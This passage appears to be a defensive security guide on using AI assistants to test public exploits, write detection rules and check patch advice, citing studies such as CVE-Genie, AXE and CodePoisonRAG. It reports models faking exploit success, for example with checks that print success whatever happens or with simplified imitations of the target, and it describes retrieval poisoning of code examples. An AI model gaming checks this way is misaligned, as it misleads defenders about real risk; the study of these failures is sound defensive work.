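- Some simulated the flaw. For a library that unpacks archives, the model wrote its own unsafe unpacking routine and attacked that instead of the library.
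- Some used a check that had nothing to do with the flaw. Another Dubbo exploit looked for a test file but printed a success message even when the file was missing.
- Some used the software as intended. For a flaw that lets an attacker smuggle in commands, one exploit simply created the expected file by ordinary means.

Exploits like these would probably report success on a patched system too. Each of PoC-Gym's test cases included a patched version of the project, but whether an exploit passed depended only on the vulnerable version. Running each exploit against both versions could have exposed many of the false successes, even without knowing where the flaw was.

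### Critic agents

A second model can also catch some of these faults. In *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), some agents install the vulnerable software, write an exploit or copy one from an advisory, and write a separate program to check whether the exploit worked. Other agents read the logs and the checking program, and send the work back if it looks faked or incomplete. The system reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

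The researchers found that agents repeated certain installation mistakes. When a product would not install, they sometimes built a simplified imitation of it, which could make a worthless exploit succeed. They also installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, which would make a working exploit fail. Some assumed, without checking, that a server had started.

To test the critic that reviewed the checking programs, the researchers removed it and ran the system on 15 CVEs that the full version had reproduced reliably. Only eight were still genuinely reproduced. The paper also reports a 47% increase in false reproductions, which suggests that the system wrongly counted the other seven as successes.

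One of the paper's examples is a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library for analysing database commands. Deeply nested brackets make the library call itself too many times, and Python stops with a "RecursionError". The agent's first checking program accepted any run that ended in an error and had that word in its output, so an exploit could pass without triggering the flaw. After the critic objected, the agent wrote a new program that checked that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error came from a particular sqlparse file.

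The improved program still loads the exploit into its own process, where malicious code could tamper with the check. That risk may be acceptable for exploits that CVE-Genie's own agents wrote, but a stranger's exploit needs a check that the exploit can't access.

The researchers reviewed 50 of the reported successes by hand and found all of them correct, though with a sample that small, the false success rate could still be as high as about 6%. They also reviewed 50 of the 413 reported failures and found that 12 were correct exploits, which the system had rejected because the agents had not recorded enough proof. If the same share holds for all 413, about 100 of the reported failures were successes.

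Nearly half of the failures (198) reached the limit of 45 minutes or $5 per attempt. Results for some denial-of-service flaws also depended on the test machine. Where there was no clear crash, the check used a threshold, such as three seconds of running time or 300 megabytes of memory, that the exploit might not reach on a different computer.

About 46% of the successful cases had no public exploit. Since roughly half of the CVEs lacked one, this implies success rates of about 54% with a public exploit and 48% without. The benefit was modest overall but varied by type of flaw. According to an earlier version of the paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), the system reproduced all four authentication flaws that had a public exploit, but only four of the 11 that had none. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, the rate was 46% with or without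 one.

### Working without a public exploit

In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave their agents the type of weakness, the location of the suspect code, the source code and a running copy of the software, but no advisory, exploit or patch. Using GPT-4o, AXE exploited 12 of 40 critical web flaws (30%) in at least one of five runs. A single agent with the same information exploited 17.5%. Without the source code or the details of the suspected flaw, AXE exploited 10%.

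The researchers worked out the code locations by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits. A team with a vaguer report might get worse results. CVE-Genie's 51% isn't directly comparable, because CVE-Genie used different models, covered many kinds of software and often had an exploit to copy.

AXE separates the exploit from the process that tests whether it worked. The agents work in one container, the target runs in another, and the containers communicate only over a network. A separate evaluator checks for the effects of a successful attack, such as a new file on the server or a changed database.

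The researchers examined 25 of the failures, some of which had several causes. In 15, the agents misunderstood the flaw. In 11, they attacked the wrong part of the software, and in 11 they missed a precondition, such as logging in or switching on a feature.

One of AXE's successes began with such a failure. A WordPress plugin let anyone register as an administrator, but AXE's first attempt failed because the request lacked a security token and some form fields. After reading the source code, AXE sent a complete request, and the evaluator confirmed that the new account had administrator rights. If AXE had stopped after the first attempt, the vulnerable site would have looked safe. Sajadi and colleagues therefore treat a failed run as inconclusive and leave the report for a person to review.

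Newer models have since overtaken those used in PoC-Gym, CVE-Genie and AXE. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, reports that frontier models can exploit a "non-trivial fraction" of them when given an input that triggers the flaw. Current models would probably succeed more often on the older tests, but a team would still need to check each success.

Where the source code is public, it makes sense to let an agent try writing its own exploit before it runs one from an unknown repository. The agent may still install a malicious package while writing the exploit, so the same precautions apply.

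### A procedure for running an exploit

The exploit code first needs a static review and approval from a person who knows which systems the agent will attack. The agent can then prepare the test as follows.

1. Create a new virtual machine for each run and delete it afterwards, even if nothing suspicious happened. CVE-Genie starts every run from a fresh copy of one prepared machine. Containers like AXE's are lighter, but they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an exploit for a kernel flaw might escape from one.

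2. Keep credentials and private data off the machine. The model's access keys stay outside it, along with browser profiles, cloud logins and customer files. ChocoPoC would have found little to steal on such a machine. The agent also needs to treat the exploit's output as untrusted, because it can contain text written to manipulate a model.

3. Block all network traffic except between the attacking machine and the test targets. If an exploit needs the target to contact an outside server, the team can run a substitute inside the test network. Blocked connections belong in the log, since an unexplained attempt to reach the internet is a warning sign. Ullah and colleagues call their machine offline, but their agents installed Python packages during runs, so it must have had access to a package source of some kind.

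4. Fix the dependencies before the run. The agent lists every package the exploit needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies, and records the exact versions and checksums. After a review, it installs them from saved copies on the disposable machine, because installation can itself run code. Fixed versions don't make a malicious package safe, but they ensure that the exploit runs with the packages the team reviewed.

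5. Set up one vulnerable target and one patched target with otherwise identical settings. The agent should confirm the version that each target is actually running, since CVE-Genie's agents sometimes installed the wrong one.

6. Put the success check outside the exploit's reach, and write it before the run. If the flaw lets an attacker read files, the team can place a file with random text on the target and see whether that text comes back. If the flaw grants extra rights, the check can inspect the target's list of accounts. For a memory error, it can look for a crash report that names the vulnerable function. The agent that runs the exploit should not be able to edit the check.

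The results from the two targets show whether the exploit is worth trying on a copy of the team's own system.

| Vulnerable target | Patched target | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | The exploit and the check both work | Run it on a copy of the team's system |
| Success | Success | The check doesn't measure the flaw, or the patch is incomplete | Examine the check, then the patch |
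| Failure | Failure | The exploit is broken or the setup is wrong | Repair it or find another exploit |
| Failure | Success | Someone mixed up the targets, or the result varies by chance | Confirm the versions and repeat |

Even a tested exploit should run on a copy of the server rather than the live one, because a genuine exploit can crash software or damage data.

### What a failed exploit shows

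Suppose a team skips the two test targets and runs an exploit from GitHub directly on a copy of its server, and the exploit fails. The chance that the server is vulnerable then depends on four inputs, most of which the team has to assume.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the server is vulnerable, before the run | 50% | Assumed |
| Chance that the exploit is valid | 45% | Share of new repositories that VulnCheck accepted in 2026, assumed to apply here |
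| Chance that a valid exploit succeeds on a vulnerable server | 90% | Assumed |
| Chance that the exploit appears to succeed on a safe server | 0% | Assumed |

Of 1,000 teams in this position, 500 would have a vulnerable server. The exploit would succeed on 40.5% of those servers (0.45 × 0.9), or about 202, and fail on the other 298. It would also fail on all 500 safe servers. Vulnerable servers would therefore account for 298 of the 798 failures, or about 37%, so a failed run lowers a team's estimate that its server is vulnerable only from 50% to 37%.

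The answer depends on the starting estimate and what the team knows about the exploit. In the table below, a "tested" exploit has already worked on the vulnerable target and failed on the patched one, so the team can treat it as valid. The other assumptions stay the same.

| Result | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untested exploit fails once | 6% | 37% | 84% |
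| The same untested exploit fails twice | 6% | 36% | 83% |
| A tested exploit fails once | 1% | 9% | 47% |

Running an untested exploit repeatedly adds little information, because an invalid exploit will fail every time. Testing the exploit first makes the result far more informative. But if the version number already makes it 90% likely that the server is vulnerable, that probability is still close to 50% after a tested exploit fails.

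The 90% success rate for valid exploits may also be too high for a server whose settings differ from the test target's. AXE's failures show that a missing login or a disabled feature can stop an attack. A lower rate would make a failed run even less reassuring.

An exploit's success message can also mislead if it is the only evidence that the exploit worked. Suppose that one in five invalid exploits prints a success message whatever the target does. With the original inputs, a success message then raises the chance that the server is vulnerable from 50% to about 82%. There is still about an 18% chance that the server is safe, which a separate check on the target could reveal.

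A failed exploit is more informative when the agent can explain why it failed. For example, the package version explains why the sudo exploit failed on Debian 11. A log showing that the attack reached the vulnerable function and was rejected by a new check there would also be good evidence of safety. An exploit that ends without any message provides no such explanation.

If an exploit fails and the assistant can't explain why, it should report that it could not confirm the flaw, and avoid saying that the server is not vulnerable. The report should give the versions tested, the result on each target and how the assistant checked whether the exploit had worked. For example, it could say, "The exploit worked on the unpatched test server but not on the copy of our server. I don't know why, so I suggest keeping the current patch deadline."

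## Writing detection rules from public exploit code

A detection rule describes a trace an attack leaves in network traffic or logs, so that a monitoring system can raise an alert when it appears again. Teams often write rules from public exploits because they have little else to work from. In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) studied 45 CVEs, 37 of which eventually got a published rule. For 33 of those, a public exploit came first, by a median of 22 days. The NVD's CVE descriptions were little help, containing only five of the 136 paths, names and other values in the researchers' own rules.

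A rule based on a non-working exploit may match that exploit's requests but no real attack, and the team may then take the lack of alerts as a sign that no one is attacking.

### From exploit to rule

Suricata is an open-source program that inspects network traffic and raises an alert when traffic matches a rule. Sigma is a common format for log-search rules, which a team can convert into the query language of its monitoring product. Nuclei is a scanner that sends test requests described in short templates, and some defenders turn those templates into rules.

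GreyNoise, a company that records scanning and attacks across the internet, writes many such rules. h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025), in *The PoC Pollution Problem*, describe how its engineers work once they hear of a flaw:

1. They look for exploit code on GitHub, in blogs and in exploit databases.
2. They run the code against a vulnerable target to confirm that it works.
3. They record the traffic it produces.
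4. They choose which parts of the traffic to match and write the rule.
5. They test the rule on attacks and on normal traffic, and adjust it.

VulnCheck's exploit team then tries to get an attack past its own rules, according to Peterson.

The fourth step takes the most judgement. An attack may need a particular path and a particular value in the body of a web request, while the browser name in the headers is usually the exploit author's choice. A rule that matches the browser name may catch only one script, and a rule that matches only the path will flag everyone who uses that page. When Shoaib and colleagues turned every fixed string in a set of exploits into a rule, the rules raised alerts on 676 legitimate requests.

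### The Cisco cases

In July 2025, h0wdy had to write a detection rule for CVE-2025-20337, one of two related flaws in Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which controls access to company networks. The published research, from the Zero Day Initiative, didn't make clear which CVE number belonged to which flaw. On GitHub, h0wdy found exploits labeled with the other number, CVE-2025-20281, but their path and the data they sent differed from those in the research. Researchers at VulnCheck helped tell the two flaws apart. h0wdy writes that this could have taken a whole day without their help.

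The path in those exploits was `/ers/sdk#_`. Web clients normally drop the `#` and everything after it before they send a request, so a rule that copied the full path from the code wouldn't match even the fake exploit's traffic. Someone who recorded that traffic would have seen that the `#_` was missing.

The next day, h0wdy found a recorded request that referred to CVE-2025-20188, a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE software. The flaw combines a secret token built into the product with a way to write files where they don't belong. The request had the right token but the wrong path, `/aparchive/upload` instead of the `/ap_spec_rec/upload` used in the exploit from the security company Horizon3.

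Both paths exist in the product, so checking that the fake's path exists would not have exposed it. Horizon3's article reproduces a configuration file that lists the two paths a few lines apart, and both use the same scripts to check the token and handle the upload. A model that had read the article could easily have picked the wrong one. Horizon3 told GreyNoise that the wrong path works differently, so the file never arrives, and that the script in the request would fail anyway because it contains Cisco commands that the chosen interpreter can't run.

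h0wdy noticed both mistakes before writing a rule, so these cases show how a bad rule could arise, but not that one did. GreyNoise's judgement that a model wrote the exploits rests on their style and their errors. A human author's wrong path would do the same damage to a rule.

### Why a shared mistake looks like a signature

A model that has to write one rule from several exploits will probably look for what they have in common, which is a good method when the exploits are genuine. Shoaib and colleagues took 64 additional exploits for eight CVEs and compiled rules from each. Rules from 59 of them detected the attack in logs from another author's exploit, and for 58 of those, the rules checked a path that the rules from the original exploit also checked.

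Fake exploits often have a common origin, so they can share the same mistake. If five repositories use the same wrong path, that path appears in every example and probably never in ordinary traffic. It therefore looks like an ideal signature, and a model that already gives more weight to repeated claims is especially likely to treat it as one.

h0wdy and hrbrmstr recommend comparing several independent exploits, and they treat an identical unusual pattern in all of them as a warning sign. But working exploits share the vulnerable path too, and it may well look unusual to someone who doesn't know the product. Agreement between repositories is therefore weak evidence either way. The maintainers' fix is more useful, because it shows which code an attack has to reach.

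### React2Shell

React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) is a flaw in React Server Components, which run parts of a website's interface on the server. It has the maximum severity score of 10.0 and lets an attacker run commands without logging in. Several attack campaigns began within a day of its disclosure on 3 December 2025, so defenders were in a hurry to write detection rules.

Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counts nearly 145 public exploits and reports that most do not trigger the flaw. It names five that work but doesn't explain how the researchers tested the rest. Searchlight Cyber, another security company, saw exploits on GitHub that were based on a wrong diagnosis of the cause. Some didn't account for the fact that an attacker could exploit Next.js, a popular framework built on React, even if the application offered no particular functions. According to Miggo, which also sells security products,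 AI-generated explanations and untested exploits led teams to "plausible but wrong" theories.

Some of those theories led to weak defences. In JavaScript, `__proto__` gives access to properties that an object inherits from a shared parent, and many public exploits for React2Shell use it. Some teams believed they could stop the attack by blocking that word in a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the application. Trend Micro points out that a minimal working exploit doesn't contain the word, because an attacker can reach the same built-in function another way.

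A team doesn't need a fake exploit to make this mistake. Several working exploits can share a detail that the attack could do without.

Trend Micro lists four patterns that an effective firewall rule must block: `$@`, `resolved_model`, `constructor:constructor` and `_formData.get`. A rule that required all four would miss the minimal exploit in the same article, which contains `$@` and `resolved_model` but not the exact strings `constructor:constructor` or `_formData.get`. Matching `$@` alone could flag legitimate requests, because the string is part of React's own data format.

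Another misconception was that the flaw affected only Next.js, which uses a header called `Next-Action` to identify the function a visitor wants to call. VulnCheck tested an application built with Parcel and found that it relied on a header called `rsc-action-id` instead. A rule that requires `Next-Action` could miss an attack on that application.

Trend Micro also corrects the belief that Edge Runtime, a restricted environment for server code, is vulnerable. It advises teams that have patched React to search their old logs for attacks. The article is less reliable about versions because it lists React 19.0.0 as both fixed and affected.

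### How well models write rules

Shoaib and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra one exploit for each of the 45 CVEs in their study and asked them to write detection rules. They compared these rules with those from ENCORE, their own program, which translates exploit code into rules without running the code or using a language model. The test logs came from other authors' exploits, so a rule couldn't succeed just by matching the script it was based on.

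| Result | ENCORE | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs whose attacks the rules found, out of 45 | 43 | 32 | 31 |
| CVEs found through evidence of the exploit itself | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Cases where a rule for one CVE flagged attacks on another, out of 1,964 | 5 | 37 | 31 |

Most of these detections are weaker than they appear in the top row. ENCORE found 31 of its 43 CVEs only because somebody had requested the vulnerable page or a page near it. Rules of that kind raised 9,113 leads on 27,081 harmless requests, and an analyst would have to sort through those leads. The models' more specific rules also caused false alarms. Both models' rules flagged 12 of 51 legitimate requests to the map server GeoServer as exploits. Each model wrote its rules in one attempt without tools, so an assistant that could test and revise its rules might do better.

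People also write rules that flag the wrong attack. In a smaller set of 854 comparisons, rules from the monitoring company Splunk did this 20 times, and ENCORE's rules did it twice.

In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested 27 open models on rules for Snort, a program similar to Suricata. When the prompt included exploit code, the average share of rules with valid syntax rose from 67% to 75%. But after the researchers removed hallucinated rules from the output of one of the best models, ten experts reviewed the rest and considered only 37.5% correct and usable. One of the remaining rules had an alert message for SSH password guessing but matched file-sharing traffic. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) likewise found that models can write well-formed Sigma rules with weak detection logic.

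*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services writes detection rules from Nuclei templates. A model also writes ten test requests for each rule, seven malicious and three harmless. The rule passes if it classifies eight correctly, so it could flag two of the three harmless requests and still pass. The malicious requests are based on examples in the template, so they can repeat any mistake in it.

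The system therefore also asks a model how likely the rule is to miss attacks or to match something other than the flaw. In a trial on 50 CVEs, this reduced false positives by 67% and rules that matched no traffic by 71%, with no loss of good rules. A rule may match nothing because its template is bad or because nobody has attacked the flaw yet. The researchers also tried ten ordinary descriptions, mostly from the NVD, in place of templates. The system wrote eight rules, and reviewers considered four usable.

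Other researchers generate detection rules from recorded attacks or threat reports. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) used recorded requests for 281 CVEs and detected 81.5% of the attacks with no false positives. *GRIDAI* (2025) also uses attack traffic, while *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) uses written threat reports. The *GenTI* (2026) benchmark gives models threat information and scores their rules by replaying attack and harmless traffic.

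None of these evaluations appears to have deliberately given a model faulty exploits to see what rules it would write. Shoaib and colleagues chose exploits that send the triggering request, except for a flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion, where the closest public code only logs in as an administrator. ENCORE still detected that attack, but through a broad rule for everything in the same directory. Di Filippo and colleagues don't describe running their exploits, so some may have been faulty, but they didn't compare the rules written from working and broken code.

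The claim that fake exploits lead models to write bad rules is therefore an inference from cases like Cisco's and React2Shell. It seems safe, because a model can hardly write a rule with the right path if every source it reads gives the wrong one. Nobody has measured how often fake exploits lead to bad rules.

### A useless rule with a perfect score

Suppose attackers can exploit a web framework through the path `/framework/handler/exec`. Five repositories contain fake exploits that use `/api/execute` instead, as in a hypothetical case from h0wdy and hrbrmstr. A model reads the repositories and writes a rule for `/api/execute`. The team also has ten requests that succeeded against a vulnerable test server, and 1,000 ordinary requests that use neither path.

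| Test requests | Flagged by the rule for `/api/execute` | Flagged by the rule for `/framework/handler/exec` |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from the fake exploits | 5 | 0 |
| 10 real attacks | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 ordinary requests | 0 | 0 |

If the team tests only on the repositories and ordinary traffic, the model's rule detects every "attack" and raises no false alarms. The correct rule appears to detect nothing, so the team might throw it away. The model's rule raises no false alarms because it looks for a path that doesn't exist, which users have no reason to request.

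Mixing in the real attacks may not reveal the problem. If the team collects 90 requests from copies of the fake exploits and adds the ten from real attacks, the useless rule still detects 90% of the requests. The team needs to report the result for confirmed attacks separately.

Shoaib and colleagues mention an earlier system, RuleXploit, which has a model write rules from an exploit and then validates them by running that exploit. A fake exploit would pass this test unless something else confirmed that the attack had succeeded. ENCORE avoids the danger of running a stranger's code, but it can't verify that the exploit works either.

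### Broken exploits in live traffic

A rule for a broken exploit can still be useful, because attackers use broken exploits too. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that Amazon's investigators saw many attackers try React2Shell exploits that don't work in practice. The Cisco request with the wrong upload path also came from GreyNoise's live data.

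Ullrich (2026), in *Odd WebLogic Request. Possible CVE-2026-21962 Exploit Attempt or AI Slop?*, describes a similar find at the SANS training institute. The request targeted Oracle's WebLogic server and resembled an exploit on GitHub that others had dismissed as AI slop. The request had an encoded command in headers meant for network addresses, which Ullrich thought unlikely to work. He asked three chatbots about it. Grok and Gemini classified it as an actual exploit attempt, while ChatGPT's answer was that it looked more like a probe imitating an exploit.

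Grok and Gemini may have been right that somebody was trying to break in, even if the request could not have succeeded. An assistant that took their answers as confirmation that the exploit works might base its only detection rule for the flaw on that request.

Alerts about broken exploits can show a team who is probing its servers, and the same attackers may return with a better exploit. But a team that has rules only for the broken exploits will miss the working attack. It can use both kinds of rule if it labels their alerts differently, such as "non-working exploit" and "possible exploitation".

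Broken exploits also make live traffic a less reliable test. RuleForge checks whether a rule matches between 10 and 500 addresses in Amazon's traffic and whether other evidence marks more than 70% of them as malicious. A rule for a popular fake could meet both conditions, because malicious machines do send those requests. h0wdy and hrbrmstr advise starting from recorded attacks instead of exploit code, but this has the same limit, as their own Cisco recording shows.

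### Acceptance tests for a rule

A team can require a rule to pass the following tests before it relies on the rule to detect attacks on a CVE.

| Test | Condition for passing | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Working source | The exploit succeeds on a vulnerable test server and fails on a patched one | A rule based on a fake exploit |
| Necessary details | The advisory or the code explains why an attack needs each thing the rule matches | A rule for `__proto__` |
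| Unseen attack | The rule flags a successful attack with another author's exploit, which the rule's writer hasn't seen | A rule that fits only one script |
| Available data | The team's logs contain every field that the rule checks | A rule that can never match |
| Legitimate use | The rule raises few or no alerts when people use the vulnerable feature normally | The false alarms on GeoServer |
| Other attacks | The rule raises no alert on attacks against other CVEs | An alert that names the wrong flaw |

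Rule writers can easily forget to check whether their logs contain the data a rule needs. For example, Splunk's public web logs contain only the first line of each request, while the strings that Trend Micro recommends for detecting React2Shell appear in the body, so even a correct rule would find nothing in those logs.

An assistant can check the necessary details and the available data by reading. The other tests need recorded traffic or an isolated test system like the one used to run exploits. The assistant that wrote the rule shouldn't also choose the unseen attack, since it might pick another copy of the exploit it started from.

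In the first days after disclosure, the team may have no confirmed exploit to test with. It can still deploy a provisional rule, label the rule unconfirmed and set a date to retest it. Until the rule has flagged a successful attack in a test, a lack of alerts isn't a reason to postpone the patch.

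## Checking the patch advice a model gives

A detection rule can detect an attack, but the team still has to fix the flaw. When asked how, an assistant usually names a version to install, suggests a workaround, or says the system isn't affected. This advice can be wrong in five ways.

| Error | What happens if the team follows the advice | How the team is likely to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version that doesn't exist | Installation fails and the old version stays in place | At once, from the package manager |
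| A real version that lacks the fix | The team closes the ticket but is still vulnerable | From a later scan or an attack |
| An invented package | Installation fails, or installs malware if an attacker has registered the name | At once if it fails, perhaps never if it succeeds |
| A workaround that leaves the flaw open or weakens the system | The team postpones the patch while attacks still work, or loses another protection | From a test of the workaround |
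| A false "not affected" | Nobody does anything | From a second source or an attack |

### Invented packages

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that isn't in the public registry, such as PyPI or npm. Models often repeat the same invented names, so attackers can collect them, register one and upload malware under it. A developer or agent who later gets that name from a model may install the attacker's code. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.

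The usual baseline is a 2025 USENIX Security study by Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, with the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%.

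The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make these rates too low. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates, partly because it counted correct Python import names as invented packages. A module's import name often differs from the name of the package that contains it.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Registration still seems to be rare. By November 2026, people had registered 25 (about 1%) of 2,282 names that the models invented in April, and at least one of the 25 hosted malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

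Patch advice usually concerns a package the team already has. The risk of an invented package is probably highest when a model recommends a replacement for an abandoned one, or an extra library to filter dangerous input.

### Invented and outdated versions

Nonexistent version numbers are a more common problem in patch advice. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports that 27.76% of 36,870 upgrade recommendations from GPT-5 named versions that did not exist. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* extends the test to seven models. About one in four versions recommended by the older models did not exist, compared with about one in 16 for the best of the newer ones. The models had to answer from memory, given only a package's name and current version.

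The newer models also recommended no change more often, for about a third of components instead of a sixth. This was usually reasonable, since 93% to 95% of those components had no known vulnerabilities. But Claude Opus 4.6 advised no change for 603 components with a critical or high-severity flaw, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same for 536. Both models made this mistake on 356 of the same components, so asking Gemini to check Claude's advice would often have repeated it.

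These answers resemble a false "not affected", but Sonatype did not ask the models whether the components were vulnerable, and some of the components had no safe upgrade. Sonatype also sells the live version data it recommends as a remedy. In its test on 397 difficult components, the small model GPT-5 Nano invented 88.9% of versions without that data and 6.8% with it. The 88.9% figure is inflated because Sonatype deliberately included components on which Nano had failed before.

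Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, found a similar problem when ten models answered 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. Of 26,691 references to libraries, 2,998 (11%) did not match any release on PyPI. Some were nearly right. Several models gave version 4.8.0 of the image library OpenCV, for example, but the real releases had four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them outside version data helped.

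The same researchers report that 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model, included a version with a known CVE. The models probably didn't choose some of those versions, because the researchers substituted the latest release as of February 2026 when a model gave no version. The most common vulnerable version, Django 6.0.1, is newer than the training data of nearly all the models.

Agents can avoid many of these errors by looking up versions. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 programming tasks and counted how often they declared an outdated version of the main package. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Of Opus's 42 outdated choices, 30 were in scripts for GitHub Actions, an automation service, where both agents always wrote an old version from memory. Neither agent chose an outdated version on npm or PyPI, where they mostly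 used commands that fetch the latest release.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests to existing projects fixed 826 vulnerabilities by changing dependencies and introduced 924. In 87% of the cases where an agent chose a vulnerable version, a patched one was already available. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, though, and agents have chosen some on purpose for compatibility.

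Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks the registry whenever an agent tries to declare a dependency, and blocks outdated or nonexistent versions. With YUL installed, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs that had started with an outdated one. DeepSeek sometimes flagged the tool's message as a possible attack, and in one run it rejected a real release as nonexistent. When a model and the registry disagree like this, the registry's record should take precedence.

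### Errors that come from a retrieved page

Live data corrects many errors a model makes from memory, but a retrieved page can add new ones. The false advisory for CVE-2026-51303 listed SQLite 3.51.3 as the fix, so a model that recommended that version would have been repeating its source accurately. Berger warns that an agent given such a record may even try to patch code that doesn't exist.

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Retrieving package information lowered the share of invented packages in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. When the researchers put made-up package names in the prompt, the share rose by up to 45 percentage points.

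A team can trace an error by searching the retrieved passages for the doubtful name or version. If no passage contains it, the model probably generated it, and a registry lookup may be enough to correct it. If a passage does contain it, the team also needs to correct or remove that source, or the error will return.

Retrieved code can be harmful even when every name and version is right. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) added 85 examples with deliberate security weaknesses to a collection of 12,053 harmless ones. They then asked three models for 85 ordinary pieces of Java or C code, each matching one of the insecure examples. The search always ranked the matching example in the top three. The table shows how many answers contained the intended weakness, with and without a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

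| Model | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |

Code Llama produced the same weaknesses in 25 of 85 answers (29%) even when the collection contained only harmless code, so the poisoned examples don't account for all of them. On 50 other requests that the poisoned examples were not written to match, a poisoned example appeared in the top three results eight times, and six of the resulting answers were vulnerable.

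All three models were small enough to run on a laptop, and another model judged the answers. The requests were for new code, not patches. An assistant that retrieves example fixes from public repositories could plausibly copy a weakness in the same way, but this experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Fixes that models write

If no fixed release is available, a model may have to write the patch itself. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) had agents repair 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects. They checked whether a known exploit still worked and whether the patch passed both the project's existing tests and the tests the developers had added with their own fix.

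With Claude Opus 4.7, 90.2% of the patches stopped the exploit and 94.6% passed the existing tests, but only 60.7% passed the strictest check, the developers' new tests. About a third of the patches that stopped the exploit therefore failed the new tests. Some of those may be secure but break a legitimate use of the software. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, only 43.8% of the patches passed the new tests.

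*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports that only 24.8% of 319 LLM-written Java patches were fully correct. Another 10.3% passed every functional test but left the flaw exploitable, so a team relying only on functional tests would have accepted them.

At the CVE Program's July forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a chip and software company, said AI can find a real flaw and still give weak advice on fixing it.

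Both can be right. The forum's summary omits what kinds of fixes Nims was counting, and a routine upgrade is much easier than a new patch for a memory error. A reviewer may also accept a fix unchanged without testing it against an exploit.

### Five checks before installing a fix

A team can check a proposed fix in the following order, starting with the quickest check.

1. **The version exists in the official registry.** The assistant should query the registry itself. DeepSeek twice used an outdated search index for Java packages, which listed old releases as the newest. For a package from an operating system supplier, the assistant has to look up the full revision, because the supplier may have backported the fix. A package that is new to the project needs a further check, such as a link from the developer's own website, because an attacker may have registered an invented name.

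2. **The release notes or a commit name the flaw.** They may use the CVE identifier, an advisory number or the project's own issue number. If they don't mention the flaw, the fix may still be there, since developers sometimes fix a bug before anyone gives it a CVE.

3. **The changed code matches the advisory.** The change should affect the vulnerable function, or stop dangerous input before it gets there.

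4. **The tests pass.** These should include any tests that the developers added with their fix, as well as the older ones.

5. **The vulnerable behaviour is gone.** The exploit or triggering input should work on an isolated copy of the old version and fail on the new one.

Le and colleagues describe a bug in the programming language PHP that shows how these checks work. GitHub issue GH-13094 concerns `range()`, a function that lists the values between two limits. PHP gives each type of value a number, such as 5 for a decimal, 6 for text and 7 for an array. If either limit was text or an array, the faulty code added the two type numbers and treated both limits as text if the sum was 12 or more. In `range(9.9, [])`, the decimal and the array add up to 12, so PHP tried to read 9.9 as text and crashed.

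If an assistant recommends a particular PHP release as the fix, the team first confirms on PHP's website that the release exists, then searches its changelog for GH-13094. The team then compares its source code with the previous release's to see whether the faulty addition is gone. It can also run PHP's tests and try `range(9.9, [])` on both releases.

If the assistant writes its own patch instead, the last three checks still apply. The table compares the developers' patch with a more defensive one that a model might write.

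| Check | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code | Tests the types directly instead of adding their numbers | Adds a type check just before the point of the crash |
| PHP's older tests | Pass | Pass |
| `range(9.9, [])` | No crash | No crash |
| `range(9.9, '0')`, from the developers' new test | Returns the expected list | Stops with an error |

PHP deliberately accepts a mixture of numbers and numeric text, so the defensive patch could break websites that rely on that behavior. Only the developers' new test catches the problem.

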